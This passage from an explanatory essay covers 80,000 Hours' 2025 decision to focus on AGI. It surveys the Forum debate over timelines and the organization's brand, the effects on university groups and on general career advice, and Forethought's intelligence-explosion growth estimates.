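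| Advising | Already favored people interested in AI | Somewhat higher bar, especially for people with other interests |
| Job board | Jobs in many causes | Still many causes, but fewer jobs outside AI |
| Headhunting | Focused on AI | No change |
| Career guide | General advice on choosing a career | Still general, but with AI possibly earlier and more prominent |

Programs changed more when covering other causes took more time away from AGI. Adding a job listing took little time, but each article the writers produced on another subject meant one fewer on AGI. Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, said the board would treat biosecurity, nuclear security and even some jobs in the EA movement as relevant to a world with short timelines. For global health, climate change and animal welfare, it would rely more on automation and on outside evaluators such as GiveWell. Bowerman warned that coverage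 might get worse in areas without good evaluators.

The podcast changed more. Luisa Rodriguez, one of its hosts, wrote that only about 12 of its 38 main episodes in 2024 had focused on AI, too few given how urgent the staff thought the problem was. She had loved making episodes on invertebrates and global health and was sad to give most of them up. A listener argued that most people who took up insect welfare because of an episode would not otherwise have worked on AI, so such episodes took little from AI except the team's time. Another commenter, JWS, wanted the podcast to interview more well-informed skeptics of short timelines, because outsiders might otherwise suspect that 80,000 Hours had not understood the opposing case.

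### The forecast behind the decision

David Mathers, a Forum member, admired 80,000 Hours for doing what it thought was right even though it was socially awkward. But he strongly objected to the use of the Metaculus forecast. The forecast question has AGI in its title, but a system can satisfy it by passing a couple of tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a human. Mathers argued that such a system might still be unable to replace an office worker. None of the tests takes days or weeks, and none measures how quickly the system can learn a new task.

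Bowerman agreed that the question was "a mediocre proxy for AGI". He explained that 80,000 Hours internally used a definition from Google DeepMind researchers, who call a system "competent AGI" if it can match at least half of skilled adults in many kinds of non-physical work, including learning new skills. He had put the definition in a longer strategy document and cut it from the Forum version to save space. He had included the forecast mainly to show how far opinion had moved, and he knew of no closer match on a public prediction site.

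Metaculus's definition requires some skill with robots, which "competent AGI" does not, but it leaves out long projects. Its date could therefore be too late or too early for the kind of AGI that 80,000 Hours had in mind. The forecast is better evidence that opinion changed, since people were answering the same question throughout. Fenwick noted that it had moved from about 2057 in March 2022 to 2030 three years later. But the announcement had listed Metaculus as support for the claim that AGI might arrive within several years, so Bowerman's concession weakened the published case, though he still had the other evidence.

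Fenwick was replying to Maxtandy, who had cited the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 exercise in which experts and accomplished forecasters debated long-term dangers. The experts expected an advanced AI system by 2046 and the forecasters by 2060. Fenwick thought too much had happened since 2022 for these dates to count strongly against short timelines, and noted that more than 1,500 people had contributed to the Metaculus forecast. Maxtandy then argued that the forecasters had already expected fast progress and still thought extinction unlikely, so even faster progress should make them only somewhat more worried. An earlier date for AGI makes the risk more urgent but is little evidence of how dangerous AGI will be.

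80,000 Hours has since moved its date back. The copy of *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* on its own site now refers to AGI "within the next decade", and a footnote explains that the page said "by 2030" through January 2026. The organization still considers AGI by 2030 plausible, but it now puts more probability on 2030 to 2035, with no more than half on either period. In its current strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) expects AI that can do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks "likely by 2040", a deliberately conservative date chosen so that the document would not need constant revision. A five-year delay makes little difference to a student choosing a career, who would still be near the start of it when AGI arrived, but it weakens the case for hurrying because readers would have more time to come to AI through other causes.

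The forecast of AGI by 2030 looks better in late 2026 than it did a year earlier. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, released in February 2026, describes how short timelines became popular across the AI world early in 2025 and then lost favor in the second half of the year. Rob Wiblin, the host, later said it might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published, because AI coding agents improved dramatically just as he was finishing it. His *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that by July 2026 the best models often completed software tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. It also reports that the length of task they could complete half the time was doubling every four months, compared with every seven months before mid-2024. Wiblin cautioned that these were clearly specified tasks in the field where AI was strongest, and that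 models still struggled with messy work such as running a real shop. This progress makes the forecast easier to defend than it was in March 2025, but Bowerman's definition of AGI also covers messy work.

### A second organization instead

The most popular comment on the announcement came from a member called Rockwell, who was convinced that the new focus was valuable but thought 80,000 Hours was the wrong organization to adopt it. Rockwell wanted an AGI project under a new name, with at least a lean version of the old 80,000 Hours continuing under the existing name. Rockwell argued that smaller groups could not soon replace the old organization, which had thirteen years of refinement, a good position in search results and the community's trust. Rockwell added that if transformative AI was only five years away, experts on nuclear war and pandemics needed to do their best work now, whether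 or not they believed the forecast.

Håkon Harnes also suggested a separate brand, partly because visitors might be confused to find old pages about many causes beside new ones about AI. Koehler answered that 80,000 Hours was considering a second website, jokingly called "10,000 Hours?", though she leaned weakly against it. They were not considering a second organization, which would take a lot of work when they felt they had to hurry. Her main reason against a separate brand was that a cause-impartial organization ought to tell its own audience which problem it considered most pressing. Fenwick said much the same to Rockwell. The decision was about how to use the staff, website and connections that 80,000 Hours already had.

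Rebecca Herbst proposed that 80,000 Hours instead spin out its work on other causes. Fenwick replied that it had no separate part to spin out, because its programs had been moving toward AI for years. That was a reasonable answer as far as staff were concerned, but someone could still have taken over the old articles and their audience.

Jakob Lohmar objected that at least one EA organization should give career advice across causes, and that it should be 80,000 Hours because it was the best candidate. A commenter, Jason, made the same argument for AI, replying that the movement also needed an excellent source of advice on AI careers and that perhaps only 80,000 Hours could provide it quickly. Anyone who accepts both arguments has to decide which gap would do more harm over the next few years and which one someone else could fill more easily. Lohmar thought the history and brand of 80,000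 Hours suited it better to general advice, while Koehler's team thought the shift to AI could not wait.

On July 9, 2025, 80,000 Hours launched a YouTube channel about AI under a new name, AI in Context. By September, 80,000 Hours reported that the channel had more than 150,000 subscribers, over three times as many as the organization's main channel. This is some evidence against the earlier argument that a second brand would take years to build an audience. However, the channel had an established organization's money and staff behind it, and subscribing to a video channel is a much smaller step than asking for career advice.

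### Uncertainty about the best cause

One critic, zdgroff, was closer to 80,000 Hours' views than most. He worked full time on AI, was mostly persuaded of a strong form of longtermism, and agreed that AI was probably the most pressing problem. But he objected to a central effective altruist organization focusing so completely on AI, especially one that attracted people through a general interest in doing good.

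zdgroff was worried partly about fanaticism, which in philosophy means letting a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh an ordinary benefit that is nearly certain. One chance in a billion of saving a trillion future lives is worth a thousand lives on average, so someone maximizing the expected number of lives saved would choose it over saving 900 people for sure. He thought the case for putting existential risk first might depend on this kind of reasoning, and that some effort should therefore go to causes that don't. He also cited survey evidence that many members had other priorities, and the organization's own view that factory farming might be humanity's greatest current moral mistake. He noted that shorter timelines had not obviously made AGI more likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

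Koehler replied that the risks from AGI were high enough to justify the priority without fanaticism, although one might have to care somewhat about future beings. A 5% chance of catastrophe, for example, is not tiny. But her reply concerns the size of the danger, and someone choosing a career also needs to know how likely one more career is to avert it. That chance could still be tiny. zdgroff found her argument reasonable and disagreed only mildly. He thought a general organization shouldn't commit so heavily to the priority if there was a significant chance that it required fanaticism.

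Others in the thread debated whether the priority depends on longtermism. Robi Rahman argued that it does not, because people can be motivated by the thought that they and everyone they know might die. Michael Dickens agreed that this was a good reason to care about extinction, but not that it was enough to put extinction first. He thought work against factory farming looks much more cost-effective than work on extinction risk when judged only by near-term benefits, and that GiveWell's top charities probably do too.

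Messinger sympathized with much of this. At CEA, she had been very glad of Zach Robinson's commitment to a general form of EA. But she wanted a movement whose organizations acted on what they believed and did not miss "the biggest thing currently happening". She said the change could prove a mistake if 80,000 Hours lost part of its audience, misjudged the size of the risk, or damaged the community that had produced its ideas. She suggested arguing further or waiting to see how the bet turned out.

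Uncertainty about causes is a good reason for a movement to support several of them, but each organization need not do the same. Koehler hoped that people in EA would continue to work on a variety of problems while 80,000 Hours specialized. That answer depends on other organizations doing the general work, and zdgroff argued that 80,000 Hours was central enough to set the tone for them. Ben Plaut, another AI safety researcher, thought the change could well be right, but found it odd that the staff of one organization should decide something likely to alter the character of the whole movement.

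### The people left out

Nick Laing was troubled less by 80,000 Hours' reasons than by how it presented them. He found the post upbeat and "tone deaf", and thought it barely acknowledged that it would hurt people committed to global health or animal welfare. It also did not discuss what he considered the largest downsides, which were that members working on other causes would lose the support of one of the movement's main organizations and that fewer newcomers might join EA. Laing was sure the staff had considered these problems, which made the omission harder for him to understand.

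Bowerman apologized the next day. He wrote that he had come into EA through global health himself and did not want anyone in that field or in animal welfare to feel bad about their work. In trying to keep the post short, he had left out the regret that many of his colleagues felt. Koehler said that she had reviewed the draft for clarity and wished she had done more to show that the staff understood the costs. 80,000 Hours had no dedicated communications staff. When Bowerman introduced the plans for each program on April 4, he called it "an unspeakable travesty" that so much preventable suffering went unaddressed.

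Laing appreciated the replies, particularly from a chief executive. Unlike Laing, Manuel Allgaier had found the original announcement clear and sober. Bowerman did not give way, however, when Laing described 80,000 Hours as a route into EA. He answered that its purpose was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to get people into the movement. Laing replied that it played an enormous role in bringing people in, whatever its purpose, and that a frank announcement would have treated the loss of that role as perhaps the decision's biggest downside.

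### If the forecast is wrong

Harnes had also asked what would happen to the organization's credibility if AI became impressive but stalled before transforming the world. Koehler accepted that risk, writing that slow progress would probably reduce the organization's impact but would be better for the world, and that she would still feel good about having stated an uncertain view honestly. Messinger expected she would then have to "eat non-zero crow", but she did not want to protect the staff's reputation by hiding what they believed. Siebe Rozendal thought people focused too much on the harm to 80,000 Hours' reputation if it was wrong, since it would gain a lot of credit if it turned out to be right.

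A commenter called untanglerfish suggested that 80,000 Hours promise to return to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a certain amount, or if models had not reached a certain benchmark by 2030. This would reassure members who worked on other causes that the change was reversible. The organization had already said that it would look for signs that the strategy was failing, that it had a fairly high threshold for changing course, and that it would revisit its priorities after 2025. Another commenter asked when it would choose the signs, whether it would publish them, and how likely it thought it was that the decision was a mistake. Neither commenter got a reply in the thread.

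The proposal was good because an organization that hires AI specialists and builds an audience interested in AI will find it harder each year to conclude that it should do something else. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours said its priorities would change if AI were no longer the most pressing problem, but it gave no level of investment, benchmark or date that would count against its current focus. Nobody had promised to reconsider the strategy if AGI by 2030 became less likely, so 80,000 Hours could revise its forecast to refer to the next decade without changing the strategy. That may well have been the right decision, but members had no agreed standard for judging it.

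### Supporters, and CEA's response

Several AI safety researchers and organizers thought the change was overdue. Agustín Covarrubias had worried that the larger EA organizations would react too slowly to the growing urgency of AI risk. Neel Nanda praised the decision's clarity. Some people complained that advice from 80,000 Hours would now lead only to AI, and Nanda argued in reply that it was far better to be honest about strong views than to give "the mere appearance of openness".

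The commenter calebp suggested that people who have never worked at a cause-neutral organization underestimate how hard it is to run one whose stated mission doesn't match what its employees care about most. With a clear focus, 80,000 Hours might find it easier to hire people who know a lot about AI. He also thought the likely alternative was worse. Most of the senior staff would have left to start an AI project, and the 80,000 Hours name would have stayed with a very different organization. This is perhaps the best reply to Rockwell, whose plan depended on having both the brand and people who wanted to run a general 80,000 Hours.

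Oscar Howie, Robinson's chief of staff, replied for CEA. He quoted Robinson's statement that EA was bigger than any one cause and said that CEA's approach had not changed. He endorsed the way 80,000 Hours had made its decision, writing that Bowerman and his colleagues were putting EA principles into practice, even if CEA might disagree about particulars. He was sad that 80,000 Hours would no longer contribute so directly to looking after the community, and he expected CEA to fill some of the gaps. When someone suggested that CEA start its own job board and advice service for all causes, Robinson replied that he wanted both to exist but that CEA did not have the staff.

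Howie's response kept relations friendly, and it was consistent, since two organizations can use the same method for different jobs. It also supports Arepo's complaint the year before about CEA's principles. If the same principles can lead one organization to concentrate on AI and another to refuse, members cannot predict what either will do by knowing the principles.

### Results since the change

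80,000 Hours left Effective Ventures on April 1, 2025, less than two weeks after the announcement, and became independent with its own boards. In a September review, it reported that the change seemed to have raised energy and excitement among the staff. Its headhunters, who give employers lists of promising candidates, had used language models to cut the human work on a search from between two and five hours to as little as five minutes. The organization warned that the review was more positive than it would otherwise have been, because it had kept the text short and challenges were harder to write about clearly.

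Video was the most visible success. The first long film on AI in Context had 5.1 million views by September. It is a 34-minute account of the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI development accelerates out of control. A second film, about an incident in which the chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, came out in October and passed three million views, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the end of 2025. By September, people had spent more than twice as many hours with 80,000 Hours' material as in all of 2024, mostly because of the videos. The podcast also set records for viewing time, though staff suspected that its new YouTube audience was less engaged than its listeners elsewhere.

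Website visits fell in the second half of 2025, which 80,000 Hours attributes mainly to cutting its annual marketing budget from about $3 million to $1 million. It made the cut after spending $4.8 million on advertising and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years and finding that they did not attract promising users as cheaply as it wanted. The narrower focus on AI began in the same year, so it is impossible to tell from the visitor figures how many readers left because of it. Advisers also held about 20% fewer calls because they had become more selective about applicants.

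Job placements are a better measure than views because the organization exists to change careers. In its late 2025 update, 80,000 Hours reported that it had learned of about 181 new placements from its job board by surveying 91 employers. Among the 45 employers that gave usable answers, about a fifth of the top candidates came from the board. Employers rated the board 8 out of 10, as they had in 2024, though they were getting more weak applicants from it. Headhunting grew quickly too. In August 2026, De Santis wrote that the service had helped place more than 40 people since 2025 and had run 187 searches for 79 organizations in the latest quarter. About half of the people employers eventually hired had never been in its database, so the team was recruiting someone to expand it.

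Those figures show that employers use the services, but not that the change of strategy improved them. Headhunting already focused on AI before March 2025, and the job board still lists other causes. A fair test would compare how many people moved into AI work because of 80,000 Hours before and after the change, and subtract those who no longer found good work in other fields. The organization has not published such a comparison. It has replaced its long reviews with short updates every six months, and in September 2026 the latest on its *Organisational reviews* page still covered the second half of 2025. The more recent headhunting figures come from a recruitment post, so there was good reason to present an encouraging picture.

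Within months of 80,000 Hours announcing its focus on AGI, its website team had published profiles of AI-enabled power grabs, catastrophic misuse of AI, and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the future without any sudden takeover. In December 2025, 80,000 Hours released an audio version of Rose Hadshar's profile of extreme power concentration. Koehler had wanted this broader coverage, having complained that the old site did not cover the variety of risks from AI. One such risk is that a small group could use perfectly obedient AI to seize power.

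Possibly sentient digital minds got less attention. In its 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours includes possible digital beings among those whose welfare counts, but the examples it gives of its focus are misaligned AI, extreme concentration of power and AI-enabled biological risks. Benjamin Todd, the organization's co-founder, discussed AI welfare as an undervalued concern in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* (2026), a podcast interview about his new edition of the career guide.

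Penguin Random House published that edition in late May 2026. It is still a book about finding a fulfilling career that does good, with two added chapters on AI's effects on the job market and the case that AI is the most pressing issue facing society. Todd promoted it more urgently than its contents might suggest. The 80,000 Hours Podcast's *We're updating our career advice for the strangest time in history* (2026) cites some leading researchers' prediction of a 60% chance that AI systems will begin automating AI research by the end of 2028, and warns that the chance to influence the future may be closing fast.

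80,000 Hours reconsidered its focus on AGI after 2025, as it had promised, and kept it. In its May 2026 strategy, it called the dangers of advanced AI the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". It had 50 staff by then, and Koehler announced eight more openings that month for people who cared about making advanced AI go well.

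## Career advice and student groups after the change

Students who had not yet chosen a cause had the most to lose from 80,000 Hours' focus on AGI. At the University of Chicago, the EA group's organizers ended each introductory course by asking students to sign up for one-to-one career advice from 80,000 Hours. A student who had just read about malaria, factory farming and pandemics could then ask an adviser what to do next.

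### How newcomers found the movement

In the *EA Survey 2022*, 13.5% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, second only to personal contacts (22.6%). But more respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved (about 58%) than said the same of personal contact with people in the movement (44%). By 2024 the share who had first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours was 15.8%, and among the newest members it was almost 25%. These figures are probably somewhat high, since 80,000 Hours directs its readers to the survey. Without the respondents it sent, its 2024 share falls to 11.5%. Local and university groups had introduced about 8% of respondents.

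Romain Barbe, who managed the French translation of the career guide, wrote in a comment on the announcement by 80,000 Hours and Bowerman that he had found effective altruism while looking for ways to do good through his career. He was quite sure he would have skipped a website about AI or existential risk. He later came to see existential risk as a top priority, and gave the largest part of his 2024 donations to work on AI. Barbe warned that with a narrow brand, the movement could lose the 13.5% of members who come in through 80,000 Hours. That figure overstates the direct loss, because some of those people would have liked the new site or heard of EA elsewhere. But it also leaves out the larger number who heard of EA elsewhere and then relied on 80,000 Hours to get involved.

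Chana Messinger of 80,000 Hours thought the change was "definitely a hit" to the number of people entering the movement, though she doubted that AI still seemed abstract to newcomers. Her colleague Arden Koehler thought the audience might shrink, but she hoped the urgency of the new message would attract others, such as older people. 80,000 Hours planned to keep presenting itself as an organization for impactful careers in general. David Reinstein, a Forum member, worried that people might therefore assume it was taking care of advice on global health careers, and that nobody would then start a replacement.

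### Counseling or recruitment

Noah Birnbaum, one of the Chicago organizers, wrote on the day of the announcement that he and his colleagues had already felt uneasy about recommending 80,000 Hours to students for advice on all kinds of EA careers, because they knew how much it leaned toward AI. He now expected to stop sending students there and did not know where to send them instead. A former Chicago organizer who writes as henryj thought the change was a net loss for university groups, because the prospect of a personal call had been "a powerful carrot", even though 80,000 Hours granted few of them, and the exercises that went with it were useful in themselves.

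Some groups relied less on 80,000 Hours. An organizer called akash had already required participants in the introductory course to discuss their careers with a mentor, using a worksheet from 80,000 Hours. He thought groups could keep assigning the career guide, which remained general, and recommend the job board mainly to students interested in AI. Jess Binksmith of 80,000 Hours suggested offering students a choice of advisers and explaining what each one might overlook.

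Nick Laing thought organizers could once refer people to 80,000 Hours in good conscience because it at least seemed open to a range of causes. Sending them there now felt to him like "a bit of a bait and switch". Neel Nanda replied that open advocacy is better than apparent neutrality. This addresses Birnbaum's unease well, because an organizer can now tell students exactly what kind of advice they will get.

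Jason thought that an adviser must first choose how far to follow the client's aims and how far to influence them. The options range from counseling to recruiting for a cause. Honesty requires an adviser to be open about that choice, but it doesn't determine which option to pick. For example, a therapist who keeps personal opinions in the background is not deceiving anyone. Jason did not think 80,000 Hours had ever been a counseling service. He compared its old approach to a doctor and patient deciding on treatment together, and he thought it was moving toward filling whichever roles it judged most valuable.

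Nanda's argument answers the complaint about misleading students but not the complaint about a missing service. Birnbaum and henryj wanted counseling for students who had no cause yet, while 80,000 Hours judged its work by its effect on the world's problems. Suppose a student wants to help animals and has heard the case for AI without being persuaded. A counselor would help the student find the best job in animal welfare. A recruiter would make the case for AI again and, if that failed, would do more good by talking to someone else. Even if the recruiter is honest about this, the student leaves without advice on animal welfare jobs.

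People who accept the case for working on AI may still need advice about other careers. A commenter called huw broadly agreed that working on AI safety could be a good idea and thought he might be decent at it, but he had decided against it, partly because he expected it to "totally fry my nerves". He asked whether 80,000 Hours could direct such people to other advice. Koehler replied that this was one reason 80,000 Hours did not recommend AI to everyone, though it had written nothing official about it.

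### Who gives general advice now

Jason expected other organizations to fill the gap. He saw no reason for career advice to be a natural monopoly, so he thought a replacement should appear if there were willing advisers, people who wanted advice, and funders. Conor Barnes already saw a rough division of labor among job boards. The 80,000 Hours board concentrated on existential risk, Probably Good's leaned more toward global health, and Animal Advocacy Careers covered animal welfare. Zach Robinson had explained that CEA lacked the staff for a general advice service, and he also named Probably Good as the natural organization to run one.

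Probably Good received money to expand before 80,000 Hours announced its change. Open Philanthropy's *Probably Good general support 2024* records a grant of $2 million over two years. Probably Good's *We grew ~10x last year* (2026) reports that, over about a year and a half, the organization then rebuilt its advising program almost from scratch, hired two advisers and held more than 500 calls. It says it helped more than 85 people move into impactful careers and more than 190 change their plans.

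Probably Good's growth rates are less impressive than they sound because it had been tiny. It reported 17 times as many career moves as in its previous evaluation period, which implies only about five in that earlier period. Its job board now gets more than 150,000 clicks a year on roles, 38 times the earlier figure, which implies about 4,000 before. Its newsletter has 13,000 subscribers, while 80,000 Hours had 88,000 in 2016. Probably Good also tried headhunting and workshops, but paused both because its advisers were running them in their spare time. When a reader asked how it knew that people would not have changed careers anyway, it said that it asks them how likely they would have been to do so and checks which services they used, and that it was still developing the method.

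Its advice is nonetheless close to what Birnbaum was looking for. It talks to people who want a broad view across causes and may then refer them to a specialist. Its job board is also broad. In a discussion of a 2026 essay by Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, one commenter counted 148 jobs the board had published in four days, only ten of them categorized as AI safety.

Probably Good's two advisers cannot serve the whole movement. About 1,700 people finished introductory courses that CEA ran or supported in 2025. Probably Good's 500 calls come to about 330 a year, enough for one course graduate in five if it advised nobody else, though not every graduate wants a call, and 80,000 Hours turned many applicants away too.

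Students interested in animals have a more established alternative in Animal Advocacy Careers, which filled 105 roles at animal advocacy organizations in its first five years. In 2024 it helped 26 people into such roles and held over 100 coaching sessions, and it hired another adviser, aiming to hold 240 sessions in 2025. Coaching accounted for only some of the 2024 placements, as the calls led to eight known career changes that year. Open Philanthropy lists grants to the organization of $1.5 million for its general work in 2025 and a separate $500,000 for coaching. Another career service, High Impact Professionals, ran all its programs in 2025 with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff, and then received a grant from the same foundation that funded it for two more years.

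Jason's prediction has come partly true, but one foundation has paid for much of the replacement. If its priorities change, general career advice could become scarce again, even if many people want it. Fields without a specialist adviser also remain at a disadvantage. 80,000 Hours and Bowerman had suggested that someone start an organization for careers in the parts of biosecurity or nuclear security unconnected with AI. Neither Probably Good nor Animal Advocacy Careers specializes in those fields.

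CEA developed a four-day bootcamp as an alternative to the usual eight-week course and called the early signs promising. Robinson had also suggested that CEA's Opportunities Board could list more jobs across causes. The number of visitors who clicked on at least three listings rose from 504 in 2024 to 1,273 in 2025. CEA did little to advertise the board because it was not confident that it was ready for more people.

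### AI safety groups on campus

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) wrote that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups at universities. He thought this was probably a mistake, at least to the extent it was happening, though he admitted that he did not know the details of local groups.

*AI safety field building vs EA CB*, written in 2023 by an organizer who had run groups of both kinds, reports that AI safety programs at MIT received about five times as many applications as EA programs, despite similar outreach. The gap was wider among students with relevant skills. Around two dozen winners and top performers from international science and mathematics competitions took part in the AI programs, but very few joined the EA ones. The organizer saw roughly the same pattern at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge. These universities have unusually many students who could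 do technical research, so the difference may well be smaller elsewhere.

Application numbers also overstate how many students a group keeps. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* estimates that fewer than 20% of the people who take the introductory program it describes become engaged members. But nearly all of the organizers and engaged members had taken the program, so a large intake still matters.

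Some EA groups may have lost organizers before they lost students. A commenter on MacAskill's essay, cb, recalled that in 2022 the AI safety group at university was far more serious and intellectually alive than the EA group. The AI safety group's founders had EA values but wanted to focus on AI. On a campus like that, the AI safety group grows at the EA group's expense even if no student chooses between them.

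Other EA groups had troubles unrelated to AI. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, a former president of Columbia's group explains resigning over poor standards of reasoning, retreats that could be manipulative, and paying student organizers. FTX also collapsed just before interest in AI surged. According to Longterm Wiki, completions of the introductory course in the Netherlands fell from 291 in 2022 to 212 in 2023, while organizers saw students turning toward AI safety. If an EA group shrinks after a scandal and an AI group opens the next year, the AI group seems to have displaced it, even if the two events are unrelated.

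AI safety groups are also less common than talk of them displacing EA groups suggests. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, found them at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. The other 63, including Duke, the University of Pennsylvania and Johns Hopkins, had no AI safety group that could displace an EA group. Chin and Rodskog did not count EA groups, so their figures do not show how many universities have both kinds or neither.

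University EA groups and AI safety groups now have separate sponsors. Open Philanthropy used to fund both directly, but it handed the EA groups to CEA and later most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, which works to build the AI safety field. Open Philanthropy said that its opinion of student groups had not changed and that organizers needed more active support than it could give. Kairos mentors the founders of new groups, and in July 2026 it was also funding Chin and Rodskog to find them. The pair search social media and online communities for likely founders, then help those students recruit partners, build a website and apply for further support.

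EA groups were also growing, according to CEA's own figures. CEA supports many groups through a standard program and gives others closer help through a pilot program.

| CEA program | Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard support | People at introductory events | about 1,000 | about 1,500 |
| Standard support | Graduates of introductory courses | about 650 | about 700 |
| Standard support | Highly engaged members | about 200 | about 275 |
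| Pilot | People at introductory events | 205 | 638 |
| Pilot | Graduates of introductory courses | 113 | 235 |
| Pilot | Highly engaged members | 36 | 84 |

These totals could have risen because CEA supported more groups, even if the typical group stayed the same size. In the standard program, attendance at introductory events rose by half, but the number of course graduates rose by only about 8%. Still, the figures make a general collapse of EA groups seem unlikely. CEA also reported that some groups had revived, including the one at Stanford, one of the campuses where AI programs had been drawing far more applicants, so an EA group can evidently recover where AI safety is popular.

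Organizers of a revived group have to decide what to teach. In the discussion of Reardon's essay, one commenter said that half of the potential audience thinks AI is clearly the biggest thing happening and half thinks it is clearly overhyped, so one course can hardly suit both. Reardon replied that EA should be where people form such views, by comparing different perspectives. Chris Leong suggested splitting the introductory course into two, each including a little of the other's material. That would make each course easier to teach, but students would have to choose between them before hearing much of the argument.

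### MacAskill's timing argument

MacAskill's case for keeping EA groups on campus depends largon the age of their members. Writing in October 2025, he supposed that the median member is 20 and that almost all members need three years before they can contribute meaningfully to AI safety. A student who joined then would therefore start contributing in 2028 at the earliest. That would leave a few years for useful work if AGI arrived around MacAskill's median date, but almost none if it arrived sooner, and he thinks the field most needs extra technical researchers in those earlier scenarios.

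Students have more time to prepare for some other problems, such as what rights AI systems should have, which will still matter after it is too late to change how alignment turns out. MacAskill thought an AI takeover was less likely if AGI came late or developed slowly, which would make these problems relatively more important. He added that students have the time and the appetite for big, strange ideas, which suits them to fields that few people take seriously yet. He did not consider the argument conclusive, but he expected it to become stronger over the next couple of years.

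The argument depends heavily on the three years. Chin and Rodskog write that talented students often go from vague interest in AI safety to a full-time job in six to twelve months. On that schedule, a student who joined a group in late 2025 could have been at work by the end of 2026. Chin and Rodskog were recruiting and had the best students in mind, and a student who gets a job may not make a difference in it. Even so, the argument is much weaker for students who can move that fast, and AI safety groups most want these students.

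Supporters of AI safety groups have drawn a different conclusion from the same shortage of time. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* argues that human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do nearly all remote work, so groups are "on a deadline" and should reconsider how they use their resources. It cites a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo that gave AI a 38% chance of reaching that point in 2025 or 2026 and a 12% chance in 2027. The first of those years has passed and the second nearly has. Excluding both and scaling up the rest of the forecast proportionally gives a chance of about 19% for 2027. A student who joined in 2025 and needed three years therefore has better odds of being ready in time than the original forecast implied, though one who joined in the fall of 2026 and needed the same amount of time would not be ready until 2029.

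The timing argument also supports work on causes unrelated to AI. If AGI is decades away, a student who trains for work on factory farming or malaria will have time for a full career in it. MacAskill used the argument to support a wider set of AGI problems, but timing alone does not favor those problems over the movement's older ones, so he also needs his separate claims about how important and neglected the AGI problems are.

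MacAskill thought the best objection, and a strong one, was that AI safety groups are booming, so organizers who run an EA group instead miss the chance to bring in students who are excited about AI right now. The applications at MIT suggest how large that loss could be. He said his overall view would depend on the campus. Where possible, he wanted AI safety groups to cover more of the problems beyond safety and each campus to have an EA group as well, with many shared events on those topics.

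cb thought such topics could make EA groups exciting again, but worried that they would also encourage a habit of sitting around discussing ideas without acting on them. The other obstacle is finding enough organizers. It can be done, since Chin founded an AI safety group at the University of Virginia in his last year there and also played a small part in reviving its EA group. But he and Rodskog started their project because most leading American universities had not produced even one student willing to found an AI safety group.

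## Forethought's case for AGI problems beyond alignment

On March 11, 2025, MacAskill launched Forethought with Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar to study the problems he had wanted students to take up. Dalton was CEA's former executive director, and Davidson had written reports on AI timelines at Open Philanthropy. The team had started work in mid-2024, using what was left of the legal and administrative structure of the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, an older group in which MacAskill had also been involved. They considered about 500 names but still preferred Forethought, and they apologized for the confusion with the older group.

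Forethought calls its field AI macrostrategy, or research on the largest questions about how humanity should handle advanced AI. It planned to stay small and to write for specialists in think tanks, companies and government rather than lobby politicians. Fin Moorhouse, Rose Hadshar and Lizka Vaintrob were also on the team by August. Two wealthy donors had funded the work until about March 2026, and Forethought wanted another $1 million to $2 million so that it could hire more easily and depend less on them. One commenter asked why Forethought did not name the donors, given how many conflicts of interest there are in AI. Forethought's later appeal on Manifund, *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems*, adds the more practical aim of finding specific people who will act on the research.

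MacAskill said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he chose his subject because he was looking for neglected problems about as important as AI takeover or engineered viruses. Companies were openly trying to build AGI, he said, yet nobody had described a good society in which people lived alongside trillions of AI systems, and as a moral philosopher he had "no clue" himself. In 2012 and 2013 he had taken part in seminars for Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger of losing control of AI. He found them frustratingly remote from practice, but the ideas became enormously influential. He hoped early work on other AGI problems could have a similar influence, though one famous success is little evidence of how often such work succeeds.

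### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) on the day of the launch. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid increase in what AI can do, soon followed by rapid technological change.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument starts from two rates of growth. In early 2025, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many equally good models each year as the year before. That is growth of 2,400%, compared with about 4% for human research effort, so they describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster. The comparison leaves out any gain from making each model smarter.

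This growth makes little difference to the world's total research while AI does only a small share of it, but it would make an enormous difference once AI could do as much as people. MacAskill and Moorhouse call that point parity and expect it within two decades, perhaps well within one. In their example, AI starts with the equivalent of 100,000 expert human researchers. Growing 25-fold a year, these would outnumber the world's roughly ten million human researchers in about a year and a half.

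The trends cannot continue forever. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought the largest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before electricity ran short, so they worked out two cases for the ten years after parity. Training runs have already stopped growing in the cautious case, while in the aggressive one they still have room to grow and AI also speeds up the research that improves AI. That feedback sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the performance of the software. They considered this about as likely as not.

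| Growth per year | Early 2025 | After parity, cautious | After parity, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | 4.5x | none | 2x |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3x | 2.5x | 5x |
| Computing power for running models | 2.5x | 2x | 2.5x |
| AI research effort | at least 25x | 5x | 25x |
| Total increase over ten years | – | about 10 million-fold | about 100 trillion-fold |

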